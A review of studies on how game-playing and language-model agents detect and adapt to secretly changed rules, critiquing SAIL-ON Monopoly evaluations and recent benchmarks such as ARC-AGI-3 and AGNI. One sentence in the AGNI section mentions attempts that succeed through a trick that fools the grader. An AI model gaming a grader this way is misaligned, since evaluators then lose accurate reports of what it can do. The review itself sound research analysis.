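Multiplying every payoff by 100 left all the scores unchanged. Reversing the order of the payoffs, so that S became the highest and T the lowest, had one of the largest effects. Across the 20 changes, the average scores of 27 of the 30 strategies differed from their original scores at the 99% significance level, and one more differed at the 95% level.

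The scoring method explains most of this pattern. A round has a winner only if one player cooperates while the other defects. The defector then gets T and the cooperator gets S, so the winner depends on which payoff is larger. T is still larger in seven of the altered sets, the two are equal in six, and S is larger in seven. The last seven are exactly the changes the paper lists as high-impact.

This also makes the figure of 27 strategies less impressive. Suppose a strategy ignores the payoffs and originally scores 0.6. It would score 0.6 in seven of the altered games, 0.5 in the six where nobody can win, and 0.4 in the seven where the winners and losers swap. Its average would be 0.5, and the researchers' test would give a t-value of 5.2, above the 2.9 needed for significance at the 99% level. A strategy that started at 0.51 would get the same t-value, apart from random variation. The test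 can therefore detect a change in scores even when the change is small.

A large impact doesn't mean that adapting would help, either. One of the altered games sets all four payoffs to 100. This moves every score to 0.5, but adapting can't help because no choice affects the result. Another altered game lowers R to 1 and raises P to 6, so mutual defection earns six times as many points as mutual cooperation. This matters a great deal to a player who wants as many points as possible, but it barely changes a measure based on wins, because T is still larger than S.

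The best strategy also depends on whether a player wants wins or points in the game where S is 15,200, T is 1,110, R is 6 and P is 1. The paper calls cooperation "dominant" there, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. That is true for a player who only wants to beat the opponent, but a player who wants points does better by defecting against a cooperator, scoring 1,110 instead of 6.

Each pair of ten poker strategies played 1,000 hands under the standard rules and under each of five rule changes. A strategy's score was its share of the total cash at the end. Making players exchange hands before the showdown had the largest impact, about 0.09, followed by restricting them to folding or betting everything after the first three shared cards, at about 0.07. Shuffling the ranking of hands, shuffling the ranking of cards, and removing all cards below ten had less impact.

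A new ranking of hands would matter much more to a skilled player than to several of the ten strategies, which barely depend on their cards. One calls whenever it can afford to, another keeps doubling the bet, and a third acts at random. The random player had the highest average score across the five changes, probably because it had no plan that the new rules could disrupt.

Three of the 30 Prisoner's Dilemma players use Q-learning, which adjusts their choices according to the payoffs they receive, but the researchers treat all 30 as fixed and give none of them a way to detect or characterise a change. The study therefore shows which changes disturb a particular set of strategies, but it doesn't show whether adapting works. To measure the value of adapting, the researchers would also need to compare the scores of an adapted strategy and the unchanged one in each altered game.

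## How well did agents do in independent tests?

SAIL-ON's outside evaluators measured how often each Monopoly agent detected a secret rule change and how often it won afterwards. The win rates are harder to interpret because an agent can win many games just by being better at Monopoly than its opponents.

### The 2021 evaluation

In 2021, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues reported 100-game trials of their one-step agent. Before any rule change, it won 76.5% of its games against three of the evaluators' agents, while the best competing team's agent won 63.6%. A player only as good as its three opponents would win 25%.

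The table gives the results after the change. Each competitor figure is the best that any other team achieved on that measure, so the figures may come from different agents.

| Kind of change | Trials correctly detected | Best competitor | Games won after the change | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 46.7% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
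| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13.3% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent won more games than the best competitor in every row except hard class changes. There were probably few competitors, since Kejriwal and Thomas mention only three teams that had been tested on GNOME when they described the evaluations.

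Small differences in detection rates could be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but rates of 3.3% (1 in 30) and 90.3% (28 in 31) suggest about 30 per row. With that many trials, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, so the rates of 40%, 46.7% and 48% for class changes are too close to tell apart.

The gap between attribute and representation changes is too large to dismiss in this way. Early false alarms can't explain it either, because they happen before the change and can't depend on which change is coming. The agent got credit in about 90% of trials with easy and medium attribute changes, so if the evaluators timed all the changes similarly, early false alarms spoiled only about 10% of trials. The agent must therefore have missed most of the medium and hard representation changes.

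### Winning without detecting the change

The agent detected only 32% of the hard representation changes, but missing the rest did it no obvious harm. It won 81.6% of the games played under those changes, more than it won under the standard rules. It detected 48% of the hard class changes but won only 28.9% of the games played under them. Across all nine rows, the correlation between detection and win rate is just 0.17.

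One possible reason is that the agent valued a rearranged board correctly without reporting that anything had moved. The changes may also have made the game slightly easier for a strong player, because the best competitor's win rate rose too, from 63.6% to 67.7%. Under the hard class changes, this agent's win rate fell by 48 points, compared with 20 for the competitor, perhaps because this agent's valuation formula could not account for some new kinds of object.

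The agent won 94.4% of games under medium attribute changes, 18 percentage points more than in the standard game. A rule change can help an adaptive agent by handicapping its opponents. If a property's rent rises tenfold and three players still value it based on the old rent, the fourth can buy it cheaply.

The difficulty grades don't predict the results well. From easy to hard, the agent won more games with representation changes, and its detection of class changes didn't fall. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), a review of the programme by some of its participants, concludes that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends on the agent's abilities.

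### The 2023 evaluation

The agent that Thai and colleagues described in 2023 plans with short rollouts in an updated simulator. An outside team tested it on more than 20 changes each to actions, interactions and relations, running at least 600 trials of 100 games. The agent detected every change except 20% of the hard relation changes, which only a particular action could reveal.

It raised no false alarms in 600 trials, which is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5% per trial.

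Multiplying the paper's reaction scores by the 65% baseline turns them back into win rates. The highest score, 151.79%, corresponds to winning about 98.7% of games.

| Kind of change | Games won before the change | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Action, easy | 92.0% | 98.7% |
| Action, medium | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Action, hard | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Interaction, easy | 80.8% | 84.8% |
| Interaction, medium | 92.8% | 87.2% |
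| Interaction, hard | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Relation, easy | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Relation, medium | 86.0% | 79.2% |
| Relation, hard | 97.6% | 94.4% |

On average, the agent won 88.6% of its games before the change and 88.2% after it. But its win rates before the change (first column) range from 79.2% to 97.6%, when they should be similar because the agent was playing standard Monopoly in all nine groups.

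Luck is unlikely to explain such a wide range. The 600 trials average about 67 per group, with four standard games in each trial, so luck would typically move a group's win rate by only about two points. The test conditions may therefore have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe. No group's win rate changed by more than seven points after the novelty, so the individual rises and falls probably mean little.

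The two evaluations also don't show how much agents improved between 2021 and 2023. They used different kinds of change, and a new action by another player may be much easier to detect than two squares that swap places. According to Kejriwal and Thomas, the evaluators periodically gave teams a few of the changes from earlier tests to help them improve. The remaining changes stayed secret, but developers could learn what kinds of change to expect.

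### The same agent with and without novelty handling

Thai and colleagues provided better evidence of adaptation by comparing their agent with a copy that had its novelty handling switched off. The table gives the average win rates under the changed rules, with standard deviations.

| Kind of change | With novelty handling | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 83.2% ± 5.3 | 76.4% ± 6.3 | 6.8 points |
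| Relation | 81.9% ± 7.3 | 68.5% ± 5.2 | 13.4 points |
| Interaction | 89.6% ± 9.0 | 72.5% ± 7.7 | 17.1 points |

Both versions plan in the same way, so skill at ordinary Monopoly can't explain the differences. Measured against the 65% baseline, even the version that couldn't adapt would have had reaction scores of 118% for action changes, 105% for relation changes and 112% for interaction changes.

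The paper doesn't report how many trials produced each average. If the standard deviations describe variation between trials, the difference for action changes would be statistically significant with ten trials per version but not with five. The other two differences would be significant even with five.

Since this was the team's own test, the developers may have known the changes in advance. The outside evaluation would have been more convincing if it had included the same comparison.

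Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues also ran both kinds of test. *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds* describes their early version of Coltrane, which keeps several explanations of a change and updates its confidence in each. They made Monopoly harder for Coltrane by not letting it survey the board, so it could discover a new property only when a player landed on it.

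In about 120 outside trials of 20 games each, Coltrane detected 66% of the changes. When it detected a change, it took an average of 0.32 games to do so. Its win rate was 50.0% before the change and 51.8% after it. The second figure has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the win rate may have risen slightly, fallen slightly or stayed the same.

For their own test, Loyall and colleagues chose 11 changes and played 100 games under each with detection off and another 100 with it on. Detection raised the total from 484 wins to 545 out of 1,100, a difference that luck would produce only about 1% of the time. Two changes accounted for 43 of the 61 extra wins:

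- The red streets cost a quarter of their normal price and charged ten times the rent. Coltrane won 43 games without detection and 64 with it.
- Boardwalk stretched over ten squares. Coltrane won 39 games without detection and 61 with it.

Under the other nine changes, it won 44.7% of games without detection and 46.7% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. So most of the benefit came from changes that made a few properties exceptional bargains. An agent's average score on a secret list of changes depends heavily on how many of them create such bargains.

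### Weak opponents

The evaluators' opponents followed fixed strategies, so the win rates say little about how the agents would do against players who also adapt. A human opponent would soon notice that the red streets were a bargain and bid up their price. (Loyall and colleagues describe Coltrane's rule-based opponents as developed specifically to handle the novelty, which conflicts with Kejriwal and Thomas's account of GNOME's opponents as non-adaptive.)

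In one test, the 2021 evaluators gave Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent a stronger rival by putting two copies of it in the same game with a baseline opponent. The copies won 40.8% and 39.4% of the games, each about half the 76.5% the agent had won against baseline players alone.

Thai and colleagues set up a similar match against the hybrid agent built by Bonjour and colleagues, which uses reinforcement learning for some decisions and fixed rules for others. The hybrid had won 91% of its games against fixed-strategy opponents. In the new match, it faced two copies of the 2023 agent and one fixed-strategy player:

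| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| 2023 agent, first copy | 43.7% |
| 2023 agent, second copy | 42.4% |
| Hybrid agent | 12.1% |
| Fixed-strategy player (the remainder) | 1.8% |

Each copy won about three and a half times as often as the hybrid. Thai and colleagues report a larger gap, "more than 85%" against 12%, because they add the two copies' results together. The per-copy comparison is fairer, since two players should win twice as often as one even if all are equally good.

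The paper mentions no rule changes in this match, so the result is evidence of skill at standard Monopoly rather than adaptation. The second copy may also have affected the result, since Kejriwal and Thomas found that one of their hand-written agents could win less often on average when a copy of it was also playing.

### One change per trial

Each trial contained only one change, so even a perfect detection score doesn't show that an agent could cope with several at once, or with a second change that arrived while it was adapting to the first.

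Tests with a single change also can't show whether an agent gets better at adapting. In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that a fully developed system should be "antifragile", meaning that it recovers quickly from harmful changes and becomes better at handling them, as the immune system does. To test this in Monopoly, evaluators could introduce ten changes in a row and check whether the agent adapts to the tenth faster than to the first.

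Keeping the changes secret stopped developers from preparing for particular ones, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the results difficult for peer reviewers to verify. Nobody outside the evaluation team can check whether the hard class changes of 2021 were fair, or whether a good player could have won more than 28.9% of the games.

### Results in other games

A system that does well in Monopoly may do worse in another game, even if it was designed to be general. Outside evaluators also tested the early version of Coltrane on the pogo-stick task in Polycraft, a version of Minecraft. It detected 64% of the changes, about the same as in Monopoly, but completed the task in only 34% of the games with a change. In the team's own tests, some changes introduced so many unfamiliar objects that the planner seemed to run out of time. One of these changes only replaced the material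 of the arena's outer wall. Loyall and colleagues (2025) report that a later version recovered or exceeded its original performance in a formal outside evaluation and in their own demonstrations.

Mohan and colleagues ran their own tests of HYDRA, their model-repairing agent, but used games that outside groups had built. In the pole-balancing game, they made the cart ten times heavier after seven attempts. HYDRA's score fell to about 40% of the maximum and returned to nearly 100% in as few as six further attempts. A copy that couldn't repair its model never recovered. A reinforcement-learning agent that kept training fell to about 20% and had reached only about 40% after 300 attempts.

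Some changes made recovery impossible. When the researchers raised gravity to about eight times its normal strength, no agent could have kept the pole upright, and HYDRA searched for a repair without finding one. A low score after a change is therefore evidence of poor adaptation only if a better score was possible.

Researchers can test people to see what is possible. *NovPhy* (2023) reports results for 47 people and 11 agents in a version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player launches birds at pigs with a slingshot. The test combined eight kinds of change with five physical situations, for 40 combinations. Agents played 40 levels after each change, while people played four.

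People detected 96% of the changes, usually on the first altered level, while the best agent detected about 45%. The agents that had to detect changes for themselves looked for a shift in how often they passed levels, so they could easily miss a change that didn't affect their results.

The two agents that adapted best did not have to detect the change themselves. One of them, DQN Adapt, passed 75% of its later levels when the change affected how objects interacted, compared with 69% for people. But it had far more practice, and it did worse than people when limited to the same number of levels. It passed 0% of its later levels when relations between objects changed and 1% when the environment changed, compared with 97% and 92% for people. DQN Adapt aimed with a ready-made flight-path calculator that it could not alter, so practice could not correct its aim when the birds' paths turned upside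 down.

People sometimes adapted without noticing a change. In one combination, players had to aim slightly differently because an upward air current was stronger, and those who didn't report the change did as well as those who did. But in some other combinations, people who took longer to detect the change tended to score lower.

### Results across the programme

Ten teams built agents for SAIL-ON, and six ran evaluations. Holder and colleagues describe three major evaluations, each with more kinds of change and more test environments than the one before. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight kinds of change in three environments and a separate military one. The environments included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, pole-balancing and the shooting game ViZDoom, and tasks such as recognising images.

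The evaluators also improved their scores. A measure called *performance task improvement* compares the agent with a non-adaptive baseline agent after the change:

PTI = agent's performance / (agent's performance + baseline's performance)

A score of 0.5 means they did equally well. Because both face the changed game, a change that makes the game easier for everyone no longer looks like good adaptation. The evaluators calculated the score separately for the first and last 10% of games after the change to show whether an agent improved with experience.

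A PTI score can still reflect general skill rather than adaptation. If an agent wins 75% of its games and the baseline wins 50%, both before and after a change, the agent scores 0.6 without having adapted.

Holder and colleagues summarise the programme's lessons but don't give overall scores. They report that good performance after a change didn't depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents did well because their methods didn't rely on the detail that had changed. The 2021 Monopoly results fit this conclusion, as do the Angry Birds players that adjusted their aim without identifying why they needed to.

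Surprisingly, Holder and colleagues say that being able to characterise a change did not significantly help agents adapt to it. This does not necessarily conflict with the gains of 7 to 17 points in Thai and colleagues' comparison, because that test switched detection, characterisation and adaptation on or off together.

How much it helps to characterise a change may also depend on how specific the description is. In the programme's final phase, agents had to describe changes using the shared list of eight kinds. An agent that learns that a rent has risen from $20 to $200 can put the new figure into its valuation formula immediately, but it can't do this if it learns only that a "relation" has changed. The review doesn't break the results down by team, so it is unclear whether agents that used exact values gained more from characterising a change than the others did.

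## Do language-model agents notice changed rules and adapt?

A language-model agent chooses its moves by writing text. A program around the model, called a *harness*, describes the position, carries out the action the model writes, and adds the result to a record that the model can read before its next move. The agent usually has no explicit valuation function. Its assumptions about the game are stored partly in its weights, which were set during training, and partly in the record of the current task.

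In Monopoly, for example, a model has probably learned from its training text that the jail fine is $50. If the record shows a player paying $200, the agent can use the new figure on its next move without retraining, but it may not. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' formula uses a new value automatically once the agent has stored it, whereas a language model has to notice the payment and work out what follows from it.

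Most tests of these agents measure how well they learn unknown rules from the start. Noticing that a familiar rule has changed is a separate ability, because the agent must also stop relying on something that used to be true.

### Learning hidden rules from the start

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with hidden and sometimes counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while hard work doesn't. In another, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he refuses. An agent plays the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. It can carry its experience from one attempt to the next, but its weights stay fixed.

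The table gives scores on a common scale for eleven models, all run in the OpenCode harness. Improvement is the average score of the last two or three attempts minus the average score of the first two or three.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 |
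| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |

The last row makes people look better relative to the models, because it takes the best of 21 to 30 students in each game, while the other rows average three trials per model. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's best-attempt score rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when the model used OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

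The agents improved because they remembered earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5's scores rose by 11.4 points over a trial with the full record of its attempts, but fell by 5.1 points in a simpler harness that erased the record after each attempt.

Some methods replace the record with a summary of lessons, which can turn one failure into a false rule. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent tried a combination that failed, and its summary then ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. With Kimi K3, keeping the full record did at least as well as every summarising method on average scores and better on the other measures, but with Claude Opus 5, one summarising method scored higher than the full record.

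In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the rules stay the same. These changes slowed some agents' improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per attempt when everything stayed the same, but by only 2.23 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points, respectively. Weaker agents sometimes kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed, because they had remembered what worked without learning why.

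### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, gives agents even less help. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

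The top verified score for a frontier model on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

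Those scores come from the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. A set-up adapted to OpenAI's models also preserves their earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with this set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* also list 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

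Memory explains part of the rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness kept the model's reasoning and condensed the history.

The best agents can learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people, or more so. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. But an agent starts an ARC-AGI-3 game with no previously learned rule that it has to give up. After a rule change, a better memory would make it easier to compare new results with old ones, but it would also preserve many moves that used to work and no longer do.

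### Breaking an assumption behind a successful solution

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested what happens when an ordinary expectation turns out to be wrong. Their agents work at a computer terminal, where they type commands to do jobs ranging from processing files to machine learning. A solution might save its output in a particular folder on the assumption that the agent has permission to write there. The researchers' method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), breaks one such assumption:

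1. A language model attempts the original task several times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. A model reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them.
3. Another model proposes changes to what the agent can observe, what it can do, what it has permission to do, or how the computer responds.
4. It builds each changed environment and writes a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution works and the original one fails.
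5. The first model attempts the changed task. At least one attempt must succeed, and the successful attempts must show real adaptation instead of a trick that fools the grader.

The instructions and the test for success stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change. Seven models made five attempts at each task. The average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first of three task sets, and from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the other two. The table shows the results for the first set.

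| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% |

Skill at the original tasks does not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi 2.6 before the change and 13 points lower after it.

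AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working, so these losses don't show how much damage a typical change would do. The comparison may also favour GPT-5.5, since the researchers used that model to build the changes and kept only tasks it could solve.

### Recognising a change without revising the plan

Singh and colleagues also ran the first task set with a sentence in the instructions that described the exact change but not how to deal with it. This recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models.

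That result might suggest that the agents had not noticed the changes. To check, the researchers had a judge based on GPT-5.5 review each attempt turn by turn. The last row of the table gives the success rate from the main test.

| Stage reached on the changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
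| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised changes about equally often, but when they did, GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 96% of attempts and Grok 4.20 in only 59%. Most of the gap arose at diagnosis, where Grok 4.20 dropped 25 points, and it dropped another eight between diagnosis and revision. Its main weakness was therefore diagnosing the change, which the extra sentence in the instructions did for it.

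Models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat an approach that had already failed. On average, they spent less than one extra turn on a changed task, while the three models that adapted best spent 1.4 to 2.2. Allowing more reasoning often helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at its low reasoning setting to 61.9% at its high one, but Kimi 2.6 did best at its medium setting.

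An agent playing a game could easily recognise a change without revising its plan. For example, if Monopoly's bank refuses to sell a house, the agent may recognise that something is wrong but still ask again every turn instead of spending its money elsewhere.

The 80% recognition rate is less likely to carry over to games. A failed terminal command often produces an error message, but a higher rent or a loaded die does not. Terminal tasks also have no opponents whose behaviour could explain a strange result. Singh and colleagues' agents first saw each task after it had been changed, so their false expectations came from training and not from earlier rounds of the same game.

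### Training on changed environments

Training on ordinary tasks did little to improve adaptation. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original versions of the test tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on the changed versions.

The researchers then trained the model on 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 changed ones. When the changed tasks were altered versions of the ordinary ones, the model's success rate rose to 59.8% on ordinary test tasks and 29.5% on changed test tasks. The model may have learned from these pairs to recognize when a familiar task needs a different approach. When the changed training tasks were unrelated to the ordinary ones, the results were nearly the same, at 56.2% and 27.6%.

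Training the model to label the purpose of every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying further raised its success rate on changed tasks, to 37.9%. Extra rewards for using the labels in particular ways added less than one percentage point at best, and one version lowered the rate to 25.1%.

AGNI produced both the training and test changes, so the model may partly have learned what AGNI's changes are usually like. On a second, harder task set, training on pairs raised the success rate on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

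### A rule that changes midway

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test to a Monopoly trial. It changes a hidden rule partway through a task without telling the agent. The tasks are decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing, not games. The agent sees several measurements for each case and chooses one of four responses, from mild to strong. The rule determines which measurements matter and whether each calls for a stronger or weaker response. The change replaces one relevant measurement with another and reverses the effect of a third.

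The agent handles cases in batches and learns its payoffs after each batch. Between batches, it can invent cases and see what every response would earn. The harness deletes the real cases from the record afterwards but keeps the payoffs and the agent's own experiments. The agent can therefore notice a sudden drop in payoffs, but it has to run new experiments to find the cause.

Wang and colleagues score the decisions so that random choices earn 0% on average and perfect ones earn 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.9%. For the six models that had learned something before the change, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the next batch. In the last two batches, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

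Some of the first drop is unavoidable, because an agent has no evidence of the change until it runs a new experiment. The lasting loss is better evidence of poor adaptation. In 36.3% of the episodes where the comparison was possible, the agent gave exactly the same description of the rule before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 65.6%.

Agents noticed more often that a new measurement mattered than that an old one now had the opposite effect. In 17.7% of episodes they identified only the new measurement, and in 4.1% only the reversal. In Monopoly, such an agent might notice a new tax before it noticed that passing Go now cost money instead of earning it.

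More exploration alone did not help. When Wang and colleagues required experiments before every batch, the average number of different experiments rose from 34 to 54, but the average score fell by two points. They suspect that the agents chose uninformative cases, though they did not measure this directly. Agents that repeated old experiments after the change tended to describe it better. This may be because repeating an experiment shows exactly what is different, or because agents that already suspected a change were more likely to repeat experiments.

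The newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, appear to have no published results on games whose rules change midway. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has language models play a multiplayer game with a hidden rule, but the rule stays the same for all five trials of an episode. Researchers could test whether a model adapts by swapping two controls in an ARC-AGI-3 game after the agent has learned them, then comparing its progress with that of an identical agent in the unchanged game.

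### Writing the hidden rules down

Several of the strongest systems for learning unknown games keep an explicit world model, as the Monopoly agents did. GPT-6 Astra writes notes on ARC-AGI-3 games as compact logical rules, in a shorthand it invents as it plays. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) welcomes this approach but considers how robust it is to be the key unknown.

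A harness can also require such a model. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes the language model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Schema and 13.33% without it. Schema replayed games with scores below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. If a rule changed, a rejected hypothesis might become true, so the agent would need to reconsider both files.

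Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, go furthest in checking rules before relying on them. They mainly tested their method, WorldAbduct, on simulated business software that conceals some effects of an action. Assigning a laptop to an employee, for instance, might silently raise its priority and make a later transfer break company policy. WorldAbduct works as follows:

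1. Before each action, the agent predicts how the software's records will change.
2. After the task, a language model looks for failed predictions and unexplained changes, and proposes hidden rules that could account for them.
3. A second agent tests each proposal in a fresh copy of the software. It accepts the rule, revises it or leaves it unresolved.
4. The system stores each supported rule in a ledger, along with the conditions under which it applies, and the agent consults the ledger in later tasks.

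In one case, the first proposal was that the software automatically raised costs above a $10,000 threshold. Tests below the threshold ruled this out and showed that the software altered the cost when a user created the record. Of 64 proposals, the testing agent accepted 50 unchanged and eight after revision. The final ledgers for four language models contained 54 rules, of which 49 were fully correct and five left out some conditions.

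With WorldAbduct, the agents completed 65% to 80% of the test tasks without breaking a policy, 5 to 15 percentage points more than with the best rival method. There were only 20 test tasks, so this lead amounts to one to three tasks per model. Removing the hidden rules from one agent's ledger made a larger difference, lowering its safe completion rate from 75% to 40%. Storing the proposed rules without testing them lowered the rate from 75% to 65%.

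Unlike HYDRA's repairs, the ledger isn't limited to quantities that a designer listed in advance, because a language model writes the rules. But each test took 13 to 19 actions on average, about a third of a player's turns in a 200-roll game. A Monopoly agent in a trial would also have to run each test with its own money, not in a fresh copy of the game.

The rules in Gao and colleagues' tests were hidden but never changed, and the researchers froze the ledger before the final tasks. If a rule changed later, the ledger could make the agent slower to adapt, because the agent also uses stored rules to fill in effects that the software doesn't report. It could go on recording an effect that no longer happened. To prevent this, the designers would have to let the agent reconsider a confirmed rule when a prediction fails.
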